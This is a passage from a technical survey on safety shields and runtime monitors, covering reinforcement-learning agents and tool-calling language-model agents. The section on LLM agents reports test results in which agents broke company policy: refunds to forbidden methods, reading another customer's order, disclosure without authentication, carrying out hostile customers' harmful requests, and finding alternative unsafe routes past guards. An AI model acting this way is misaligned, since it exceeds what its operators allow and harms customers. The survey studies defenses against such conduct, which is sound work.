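Consumption also doubled at a favourable time. A submarine that leaves the surface with a full tank has taken 16 steps when 48 units remain, so it is at most 64 deep and needs at most 32 units to get back. If consumption had doubled when the submarine reached the bottom, at a depth of 92, it would have had 41 units left and needed 46, so no shield could have saved it. The theorem would still have held, because the procedure can weaken the oxygen rule too.

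People also had to write a lot before any repair could start. The *Seaquest* specification has 25 propositions and 17 numbered groups of assumptions, and the printed version contains errors. One assumption should keep the depth constant when the submarine moves neither up nor down. As printed, it applies whenever the submarine does not move up *or* does not move down, which covers every legal move and so contradicts the rules for moving. The submarine did move, so the program presumably used a correct version.

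### Who approves a weaker guarantee?

The repair runs without human approval, although it leaves a readable record of each change. Later work from the same group gives a reason to want more supervision. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, return to the bus arbiter, now with two clients and a signal, a, that is true while the bus is unlocked. The specification assumes that nobody ever locks the bus (G a), and one guarantee forbids grants while it is locked (G(¬a → (¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂))). When somebody did lock the bus, the 2023 procedure deleted both formulas, so the repaired arbiter ignores the lock.

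This was unnecessary. Weakening the assumption to GF a, meaning that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, would have preserved every guarantee because the arbiter could wait. But the earlier procedure did not consider assumptions of this form and stopped at the first repair that worked.

Another repair in the paper also preserves all the guarantees. It changes the assumption to G((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a). The new assumption is logically equivalent to the guarantee about the lock, since both exclude a grant on a locked bus. The specification now assumes what the arbiter was supposed to ensure. Whoever approves a repair therefore has to read the assumptions as well as count the surviving guarantees.

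The newer method generates several repairs and ranks them by criteria such as how much of the original specification they preserve and how well they would withstand further violations. In its case studies, it found repairs that kept all the original guarantees. Such a ranking can prevent guarantees from being dropped needlessly. When a real conflict remains, as in the mine, somebody still has to decide which guarantees are critical.

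For *Seaquest*, it is enough for a person to read the record afterwards, because a bad repair loses only a few points. The mine's operators cannot wait that long. They also cannot count on having time to approve a repair before it takes effect, because pausing the agent does not stop the water. They would do better to rank the guarantees before the pump starts, as the traffic rulebooks do, and mark those that no repair may change. The program could then weaken the others by itself and raise an alarm if that was not enough. The people responsible for the miners' safety should set the ranking, with the engineers explaining what each formula permits.

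### Searching ahead in the emulator

One early alternative to a hand-written model was to use the environment itself. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to shield agents that played Atari games. The rules of these games are hidden inside an emulator, a program that imitates the old console, and nobody had a complete model of them. But running the emulator forward from the current state shows what happens next.

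Before each move, the shield tries the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps and labels each sequence safe or unsafe. It then executes the agent's highest-ranked action among those that are safe within that many steps. The emulator is exact, so the shield needs no learning period.

People still had to define "unsafe". Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 42 properties for 31 games, each with its own labelling function that reads the number of lives, the rewards or the screen. In *Assault*, for example, the agent must not let its gun overheat. They admit that the choice of properties is highly subjective. All the agents they tested, which were among the best at the time, violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent.

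The full version of *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* calls a property shallow if a safe strategy always exists from some point within the last ten frames before a violation. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent all the agents' violations of shallow properties. The gun is an easy case because the agent can stop firing just before it overheats.

The shield guarantees nothing beyond its horizon. In *Bowling*, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins, so a shield that looks only a few steps ahead can't prevent the miss. The console has 18 possible actions, which gives 5,832 sequences of three steps and about 3.6 trillion of ten, so searching hundreds of frames ahead is infeasible.

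The method also requires an environment that a program can copy and run forward, which is impossible with a real mine. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaced the emulator with a learned model of the game and used learned estimates of danger to look beyond the end of the search. The shield is then only as accurate as the learned model and estimates.

### Learning an automaton from experience

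Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learned the shield's model during training. Their program records the agent's actions and what followed, builds an automaton from the record and solves the usual safety game on it. As the record grows, the program regularly rebuilds the automaton and solves the game again.

At first, the automaton has a separate state for every recorded history. If the water tank once overflowed after a certain sequence of valve settings and flows, a shield built from this automaton would block only an exact repetition. The program therefore merges states that seem to behave alike, so that after one overflow the shield can also block similar actions that the agent has never tried. Merging too many states would block harmless actions, so Waga and colleagues merge two states only if they share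 a sufficiently long recorded continuation.

The shield treats an untried action as safe, because otherwise it would forbid almost every action at the start and the agent could learn nothing. Before any actions are recorded, it would therefore let the agent open the valve of a nearly full tank. Waga and colleagues prove that the agent is safe once the learned automaton correctly abstracts the real system, but there is no guarantee before then. They also assume that the same actions by the agent and the environment always have the same result, and they removed other randomness from their test tasks.

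The shielded agents had the fewest training episodes with violations in all seven tasks, but the size of the benefit varied. A simulated racing car spun in 180 episodes without a shield and in about 77 per cent fewer with one. In a grid world with a second robot, shielding reduced the number of episodes with violations only from 6,996 to 5,623. It also increased training time on the water tank from 31 minutes to 101. By comparison, the tank's hand-written shield had prevented every violation from the start. Waga and colleagues still needed a written safety specification, and somebody had to divide the observations into a manageable number of categories.

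### Learning the probabilities

Two papers from 2026 rely on people to supply more of the model. They assume that someone already knows which states are unsafe and which transitions between states are possible, so only the probabilities are missing. In the motor example, that person would know that a load can turn a warm motor hot, but not how often it does.

Both papers represent the uncertainty that remains after data collection with an interval MDP, in which each probability is a range. Suppose the data show that an action has a 10 to 30 per cent chance of causing an accident, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the 30 per cent figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10 per cent figure and allows it.

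#### During training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that collects these data while it learns. By default, its shield is robust and the program recomputes it every 1,000 episodes. At first the ranges are so wide that almost every action looks too risky, so the shield allows those that seem least unsafe. A strict shield would also stop the agent from ever learning that a blocked action is harmless, so in 5 per cent of its steps the agent picks a random action, even if the shield blocks it.

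The agent therefore takes some unshielded risks throughout training. The paper compares three methods for estimating the probabilities, and only one gives a statistical guarantee after a finite amount of data. That method needs more data than the others and is not the default.

The default shield worked well in some of the five test environments. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk of an accident at each of 100 steps. Without a shield, the trained agent had an accident in 40 per cent of episodes. A shield with a 100-step lookahead prevented all of these accidents, but a 75-step lookahead had no effect. In another environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The default shield reduced the failure rate from 99 to about 4 per cent, which was similar to the rate with a shield given the true probabilities. However, the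 agent earned less than half as much reward with the default shield.

In an aircraft task, the final policy still failed in about 8 per cent of episodes, although the limit for each action was 5 per cent. The agent had found a mediocre route early and used it often, so its estimates for that route became precise while the alternatives still looked dangerous. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route.

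#### From records

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield from records of an earlier policy. The new agent does not act until its training is over, so it has no accidents while it learns. The program estimates each probability and adds a margin on both sides:

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

N is the number of times the record contains the action in that state, and δ is the acceptable probability that this one range is wrong. To be 90 per cent sure that all the ranges in a model with 100 transitions are right, the designer sets δ to 0.1/100, or 0.001. If an action led to an accident in 10 per cent of 50 recorded tries, the range extends from almost 0 to 38 per cent. After 5,000 tries with the same share of accidents, it extends from about 7 to 13 per cent.

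Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, every action the shield allows meets the limit in the real environment. The limit applies to each action separately, not to the whole run. Unlike the guarantee for the learned automaton, this one holds even before the model is accurate, because scarce data only widen the ranges and make the shield stricter. But the guarantee requires every state to have at least one action that provably meets the limit. If a state has none, the program allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee no longer holds.

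Collecting enough data can involve many accidents. Under a 20 per cent limit, the action that fails in 10 per cent of tries needs about 380 records before the shield will allow it, and about 38 of those tries would have ended in an accident. The new agent avoids these accidents only because they already happened under the old policy, when the records were collected.

In tests on four tasks, the shield helped most when data were scarce. On a frozen lake with holes, agents with little data stayed out of the holes but did not reach the goal. In a small Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs scored better on average than the average unshielded run. By the formula above, an action that could lead straight to a ghost would need more than 38,000 records to meet the 1 per cent limit used in the maze, even if it had never gone wrong. The fallback may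 therefore explain much of the improvement.

### What remains hand-written

All four approaches replace some part of the environment model, and all of them keep a human definition of what is unsafe.

| Source of the model | What people still supply | Guarantee | Safety before the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | A labelling function for each property | No violation within the search horizon, if a safe action exists | Not an issue, since the emulator is exact |
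| Automaton learned during training | Safety specification and categories of observations | No violation once the automaton is a correct abstraction | None for untried actions |
| Probabilities learned during training | Possible transitions, unsafe states and a risk limit | A limit on each action's risk, with a statistical guarantee for one of three estimators | The shield allows the actions that seem least risky, and the agent sometimes ignores it |
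| Probabilities from records | Possible transitions, unsafe and target states, and a risk limit | A limit on each action's risk, with a chosen confidence | The same guarantee, if every state has an action that meets the limit |

For the mine pump, the records would have been the most useful of these. Automata learning would have let the agent run the pump while methane was present until something went wrong, and both methods that learn probabilities would have repeated the engineers' mistake if the engineers had left "high water and methane" out of the list of possible states. But a single entry in the mine's sensor log with both signals on would have refuted assumption 2 before anybody synthesised a shield. The engineers would then have had to decide which of the two guarantees to relax, because the log could only have shown that high water and methane coincide.

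## Rules for language-model agents that call tools

Many language-model agents act by calling tools, functions such as "look up an order" or "cancel a reservation". The model writes a tool's name and arguments as text, and a program runs the call and adds the result to the model's prompt. The prompt usually also contains the company's policy in ordinary language, but the model doesn't always follow it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a policy that allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund through PayPal, and the model tried to send it there.

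A tool call already has a name and arguments, so a program checking temporal rules can tell that the agent is reading an order without interpreting a camera image or a thermometer. But the arguments can be any text, so nobody can list all the possible actions in advance, the way the designers of the water tank could.

### Authenticate, then read

The refund test comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Its retail policy also requires the agent to authenticate customers, by email address or by name and postcode, before helping them. Let auth be true when the agent successfully looks up the customer's ID, and read when it fetches account data. The rule is then:

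¬read W auth

W is the "weak until" operator, and φ W ψ means that either φ U ψ or G φ holds. The rule forbids the agent from reading anything until it has authenticated the customer, so if it never authenticates the customer, it may never read. The ordinary U would also require authentication to happen eventually, so the agent would violate the rule if the customer hung up at once.

A program can check the formula by progression, as TLPlan does, and W progresses in the same way as U.

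| | First call | Rule after the first call | Second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted sequence | Look up the customer by email, successfully (auth) | TRUE | Fetch the order (read): allowed |
| Blocked sequence | Fetch the order (read) | FALSE, because auth and ¬read are both false | None, because the program blocks the first call |

The blocked sequence occurred in a test of DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's calls against a written policy. A customer gave her order number, and the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without authenticating her.

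The formula is still too weak. In another test, a customer authenticated as Sophia Hernandez and asked to return a laptop from Ethan Thomas's order. Once auth has been true, the formula progresses to TRUE and permits every read, including a read of Thomas's order. An agent under AgentSpec, a system that checks formal rules during a run, tried to fetch that order. A sufficient rule would have to compare the customer in one call with the order in a later one, and LTL has no variables for this.

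### Agent-C's rule language

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, whose rule language does have variables. It has five basic forms, in which P and Q are tools and φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions on their arguments:

- Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂): if the agent calls P with φ₁ true, it must have called Q earlier with φ₂ true.
- After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂): if the agent calls P with φ₁ true, it must call Q later with φ₂ true.
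- Seq(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂): the run must contain a call to P followed by a call to Q, with both conditions true.
- Forall(P, φ₁): every call to P must satisfy φ₁.
- Exists(P, φ₁): at least one call to P must satisfy φ₁.

Agent-C translates these rules into first-order logic, which can refer to individual calls and their contents. With shortened names, the authentication rule for orders becomes:

∀t ( tool(t) = get_order → ∃t′ < t ( tool(t′) = find_user ∧ output(t′) ≠ "user not found" ∧ owner(order(t)) = output(t′) ∧ exists(order(t)) ) )

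The agent may fetch an order only if the order exists and the agent successfully looked up its owner at an earlier step. In the laptop case, the lookup returned Hernandez's ID but the order belongs to Thomas, so Agent-C blocks the call.

The functions "owner" and "exists" are database queries that the tools' developers write. They form part of the labelling function, and Agent-C relies on their results. It also assumes that no other process changes the data during the run.

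The customer's consent is harder to label. The retail policy requires an explicit "yes" before the agent cancels or changes anything. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records that the customer has agreed, and wrote rules that require a call to it. But the agent makes this call itself, so it could satisfy the rules without ever asking the customer.

The refund rule has a different gap. As printed, it accepts the original payment method or any method whose name contains "gift_card", but the policy allows only an *existing* gift card. Kamath and colleagues nevertheless describe the rule as a faithful translation of the policy. The rule would not reject a gift card that the customer doesn't have, though the refund tool may.

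### Enforcement while the model writes

With a model whose weights are public, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing a call:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes it and the model writes it again.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C runs the database queries that the rules need and adds the call to its record of the run.
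3. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, tests whether any continuation of this record satisfies all the rules.
4. If one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name, and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, an error message goes into the model's prompt.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this method needs, so for these models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, deleting only part of the text used up to 40 per cent fewer input tokens and 54 per cent fewer output tokens than discarding the whole call.

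Agent-C's test is stricter than progression because the solver can detect some dead ends before any rule has become false. However, the solver can choose the tool results in the continuation. In reactive synthesis terms, it tests whether the rules are satisfiable, not whether they are realizable. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens, and closing a file requires a supervisor's approval. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the rules hold if the supervisor later approves. If the supervisor refuses, the agent can't close the file, and Agent-C ends the run with an error. Its guarantee covers only runs that end without an error. Rules that depend only on past events, such as the one about authentication, don't cause this problem.

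### Results for Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues used the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They wrote the rules by hand from the two policy documents. In the table, completed tasks are those the agent finished without breaking a rule.

| Model | Retail: kept the rules, no guard | Retail: completed, no guard | Retail: completed, Agent-C | Airline: kept the rules, no guard | Airline: completed, no guard | Airline: completed, Agent-C |
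|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 11% | 42% | 35% | 12% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 17% | 53% | 31% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 26% | 53% | 35% | 17% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 74% | 71% | 38% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 77% | 80% | 70% | 42% | 44% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the rules, as expected, because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks them. This doesn't show that the rules express the whole policy. The completion rates, which are more informative, rose a great deal for the small models but very little for the large ones. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30 per cent of the airline runs. Agent-C prevented all these violations, but the completion rate rose by less than two percentage points.

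Large models benefited more clearly when customers were hostile. For each benchmark, Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 per cent of the retail runs and 12 per cent of the airline runs. With Agent-C, no model did so. Agent-C moderately increased the average time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task, from 333 seconds without a guard to 480.

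### Soteria: verifying a plan first

Agent-C checks one call at a time, so an agent may discover partway through a task that it can't finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a kind of flowchart whose branches depend on the results of earlier calls. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

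In the Soteria paper's example, a plan for cancelling a flight looks up the reservation, checks that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and cancels it. The airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the passenger hasn't already flown. The verifier rejects the plan because this check is missing, and the model uses the diagnosis to repair it. If the plan still fails after eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

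The verifier needs a model of the environment, made up of a contract for each tool that states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. A language model drafts the contracts and the policy rules, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause. He et al. ended up with 24 formulas for airline tasks, 33 for retail tasks and 41 for Toolathlon, a benchmark from which they took tasks with files and documents. The work took a few hours per benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the drafts. They had to correct some wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones.

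The agent can still deviate from its plan, so a monitor also checks every call during the run. After blocking a call, Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, first without a guard and then with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon | Violations without a guard, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
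| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 2 → 12 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 → 62 | 34 → 46 | 2 → 16 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 32 → 56 | 5 → 9 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 → 88 | 46 → 90 | 12 → 19 | 62 |

There were no violations with Soteria, mainly because of the monitor. When He and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini verified plans but no monitor, it broke the rules 12 times in the 50 airline tasks, compared with 13 times with unverified plans. Adding the monitor removed all the violations and raised the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent.

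Planning helps with rules about the future. In Toolathlon, an agent that writes a file must later read it back to confirm the result. Blocking tool calls can't make an agent do this, but the verifier can require every successful path through the plan to include that read. Planning is expensive in conversations because the model writes a new plan at each turn. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without a guard.

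### MENTOR: a game against the tools

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the shields used in reinforcement learning. It turns a company's manual into LTL formulas and solves a game in which the agent chooses the tool calls and the environment chooses the results. The solution shows which tools are unsafe at each point and which would bring the task closer to completion. A separate solver checks their arguments, because the formulas can't express conditions such as "business class only for urgent trips".

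In one example, a travel manual requires employees to check the distance before booking. For a given trip, the formula is ¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance, which has the same form as the authentication rule. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance. If the agent tries to stop without booking, MENTOR normally does not allow this, because the requested booking is an open duty. On the main benchmark, it lets the agent stop after 25 calls, so the booking is not guaranteed.

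Claude Opus 5 writes the rules in a loop of three agents. One agent translates the manual into formulas, and another writes test cases, which are sequences of calls labelled as compliant or not. A program reports where the labels and the formulas disagree, and the third agent settles these disputes by checking the manual. Anand and colleagues point out that agreement is only some evidence that the formulas are right. All three agents use the same model, so if it misreads a sentence, the formula and the test cases could contain the same mistake.

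| | Agent-C | Soteria | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | People | A model drafts them and people correct them | A model, with test cases it also writes |
| What describes the tools | Database queries by the tools' developers | Contracts that people have checked | Declarations of the results that matter, written by the model |
| Before the run | Translation into first-order logic | Verification of a plan for the task | Solution of the game, once per manual |
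| During the run | Blocks calls that no continuation can make compliant | Blocks violations and shows the rest of the plan | Blocks unsafe calls and suggests a permitted one |

Anand and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent succeeds in all five of its runs, a stricter measure than the other two groups use. In four domains of the MANTRA benchmark, MENTOR raised this success rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 62 to 77 per cent, 49 to 63, 21 to 40, and 34 to 61. The gains for Claude Haiku 4.5 were smaller, between 3 and 14 points. This measure doesn't separate rule violations from other failures, so it can't be compared with the violation counts for Soteria. None of the three groups tested its system against another group's.

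Success rates also depend on how carefully a benchmark checks the calls. In one hospital registration benchmark, the scorer ignored the calls' arguments. Anand and colleagues found that in 68 per cent of the runs scored as successful, an unshielded Qwen3 had registered patients with data that didn't match its own lookups.

### Blocked actions and completed tasks

Agent-C and Soteria mostly raised completion rates, but blocking unsafe actions can also lower them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, discusses one on τ-bench in which the guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the verifier tax.

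Part of the gap arises because the chance of a miss grows with each attempt. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and each has a 94 per cent chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46 per cent. Even if the guard blocks all ten, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

The figure is uncertain. Dantas and colleagues write that it rests on a single study that nobody has independently replicated, and they rate that study's risk of bias as moderate. They also used GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence, to assess their nine principal claims. Seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

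The other papers report similar cases, however. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, DynaGuard raised the share of retail runs in which Qwen3-32B kept the rules from 38 to 77 per cent, but the share of completed tasks fell from 26 to 10 per cent. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row because the customer hadn't confirmed them, although the manual didn't require confirmation for those calls. In their business-class example, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five of those runs the agent never booked a flight. The lidar robot that moved back and forth in front of obstacles had the same problem.

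This suggests that completion depends on what the agent learns from a blocked call. Soteria gives it the rest of a plan, MENTOR gives it a permitted call, and Agent-C makes it try again and reports repeated failures. Some tasks may still get harder under any guard. With no guard, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30 per cent of the Toolathlon tasks, but only 12 per cent of all tasks without breaking a rule. With Soteria it finished 19 per cent, all within the rules. Judged by finished tasks alone, Soteria would seem to have made the agent worse.

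### Can a model write the rules?

A few hours of checking per policy is not much work, but it requires someone who can read the formulas. Kamath and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write Agent-C's retail rules from the policy document. With Claude's version, Qwen3-8B followed the rules in every run and completed 42.11 per cent of the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the hand-written version. They conclude that models can translate policies effectively.

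The survey's evidence is much less encouraging. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into PDDL, the planning language of the competitions, were semantically correct. Several differences could explain the contrast:

- **The measure:** The PDDL figure is the share of translations with the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues measured how an agent performed under the rules, and a wrong rule does no harm there if no task depends on the mistake.
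- **The help:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the list of tools, a complete example of a rule, instructions for using "before" and a list of database queries with explanations. People had already decided what the rules could refer to, so the model mainly had to fill in a pattern.
- **The sample:** The result comes from one policy, one writing model and one small agent, with no hostile customers.

The generated rule for access to a customer's profile shows why the first difference matters. As printed, it requires an earlier successful lookup by email. The hand-written rule also requires the ID from that lookup to match the profile, but the generated one has a wildcard in place of the ID, so a person could authenticate as Hernandez and read Thomas's profile. Kamath and colleagues consider both rules correct and say that the generated one merely adds unnecessary checks. The test was unlikely to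 reveal the gap because ordinary customers ask about their own accounts.

Anand and colleagues also found that the agent's success depended on which model wrote the rules. In one domain, the share of tasks that a Qwen3 agent completed in all three runs was 64 per cent with rules by Claude Opus 5 and 68 per cent with rules by GPT-5.5, but only 34 per cent with rules by Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8.

The labelling function mattered even more. MENTOR uses a second language model to turn requests and free-text results into propositions. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the Qwen3 agent completed 80 per cent of the tasks in every one of three runs. With five open models as labellers, the rate was between 2 and 7 per cent. Without a shield, the same agent met a stricter standard, success in every one of five runs, on at least 33 per cent of the tasks. The rules were the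 same in each case, so bad labels alone made the shielded agent much worse than an unshielded one. A version of Qwen3-4B trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 68 per cent, so the labeller doesn't have to be large.

For now, the most sensible procedure seems to be that of He and colleagues, in which a model writes the first draft and people check it against every clause. People misread temporal formulas too, so they should also test each rule on sequences of calls it should block. For the profile rule, one test in which a customer asks for another customer's profile would have been enough.

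## How well people write and read temporal specifications

People need to read temporal formulas correctly to check rules drafted by a language model, and to write them correctly to translate a policy themselves. Researchers long assumed that people could do both. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began to doubt this after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed.

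### Writing is harder than reading

Greenman and colleagues had 90 students in an American logic course answer LTL questions and invent new ones for each other. They then used the most revealing questions to test 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers with some LTL experience, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions were simple, and most were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated formulas into English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

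Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the catalogue of errors to finite traces. They tested students from two years of a British course on self-programming agents, researchers at a symposium on LTLf, and beginners on an American embedded systems course. The beginners answered one set of questions after reading a textbook and a harder set after a lecture.

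| Group | People | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers with some experience of LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students on the agents course, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the agents course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at the LTLf symposium | 24 | 20% | 34% |
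| Beginners before the lecture | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

Every group did worse at writing than at reading. The groups didn't all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The researchers at the symposium got a third of their formulas wrong, for sentences as short as "Red is on exactly once", though they may have rushed.

The next table shows three of the mistakes, each with a trace on which the formula and the intended meaning disagree.

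| Intended meaning | Formula written | Trace that separates them | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red is on at positions 0 and 2 only. The formula holds, but red is on twice. | ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) |
| Once red is on, green stays on forever | G(red → green) | Both are on at position 0 and off afterwards. The formula holds, but green goes off. | G(red → G green) |
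| Red is never on for three states in a row | G ¬X X X red | Red is on at position 3 only. The formula fails, but red is on for just one state. | G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ X X red) |

People who make the first mistake seem to think F picks out the first red state, but any red state satisfies it. Fourteen people in the later study, including researchers, made this mistake, and the 2022 paper reports the same assumption in a published article on robotics. The second mistake, leaving out G, was the most common when people wrote formulas in the 2022 study. Only beginners made the third, apparently because they believed X X X red covers all the states up to the third one ahead.

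Many readers misunderstood "until". About half of the 57 students thought that r U g can hold even if g never becomes true, which is the meaning of the weak until in the authentication rule for tool calls. Others thought that r must become false when g becomes true.

Finite traces add further difficulties. One participant read G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) as requiring red to alternate and the trace to have at least three states. But no finite trace with a red light can satisfy it, because every red state requires another red state two steps later.

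None of these participants had a real system to work with or a solver to test their answers. Tools would expose some of the errors, but Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool reports nothing if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way. In synthesis, the system is generated from the formula, so it can share the formula's errors.

### Can people tell whether a specification is safe?

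Someone checking a specification has to read each formula correctly and then decide whether everything the specification permits is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested the second step with a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue agent had to avoid motionless red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan was possible.

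The 62 participants were adults from the general public and people from formal methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases from a pool of 60, and on average they got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50 per cent.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue agent to lose, and approving a faulty specification is the worst kind of error in a safety check. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they had found one winning plan.

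Self-rated familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the 13 people who considered themselves familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications came as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but neither the format nor the length of the specification significantly affected their accuracy. However, all the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

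A computer could do this check for capture the flag, because the condition for winning is easy to write down, so one could object to testing people on it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, defend a similar test by arguing that winning stands in for intentions that are harder to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". People who can't check a specification against a simple intention are unlikely to do better with a vague one.

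Researchers had nevertheless often described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but the authors. They also quote the herding robot's specification as an example of such formulas and copy its impossible region number without comment.

### An arbiter specified more than once

The sentences in the surveys were precise, but an engineer who starts from an industrial standard must first work out what the sentences should be. The best-documented case is the arbiter for ARM's AMBA bus. Roderick Bloem and colleagues published its first formal specification in 2007, with 4 assumptions and 11 guarantees. In *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (2010), Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger rewrote it with 9 assumptions and 12 guarantees. They also specified the bus master,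 which starts transfers, and the bus slave, which responds to them. Together, the three specifications have 62 numbered properties, many of which consist of several formulas.

The standard leaves some questions open, such as the order in which masters get the bus. Godhal and colleagues relied on an FAQ page on ARM's website to determine when a master should release its lock. They left out several features, including bursts of 8 or 16 transfers and a slave's option to split a burst, because these would have made the specification longer.

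The 2007 version did not use the signal that gives the type of each transfer. Adding it made two auxiliary variables unnecessary, and the new specification took much less computation to synthesise even though it was more complete. The table compares the two versions. For the 2007 version, Godhal and colleagues used the better of the published figures and their own measurements.

| Masters | Synthesis time, 2007 version | Synthesis time, rewritten | Gates, 2007 version | Gates, rewritten |
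|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 seconds | 1 second | 982 | 182 |
| 6 | 11 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 12,448 | 1,443 |
| 10 | 5.2 hours | 10.5 minutes | 45,912 | 2,825 |
| 16 | no result | 1 hour | no result | 6,056 |

The standard allows at most sixteen masters. The 2007 version failed beyond ten, and Bloem and colleagues later reached twelve with a revised version. Part of the improvement may come from the five additional assumptions, in which case the arbiter is now correct under narrower conditions.

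Godhal and colleagues advise people writing specifications to start with a simplified design. They first made the master's address and data signals one bit wide, and widened them to 32 bits only once synthesis worked. They also recommend writing the properties in the order events happen and taking special care with "eventually", which added the most to their synthesis time.

Their own specification of the bus master contains a slip that is easy to read past. Three signals tell the master to carry out a single transfer (LEN1), a burst of four (LEN4) or a burst of unspecified length (LENX), and they must not conflict. One of the printed formulas is:

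G(LENX → (¬LEN1 ∨ ¬LEN4))

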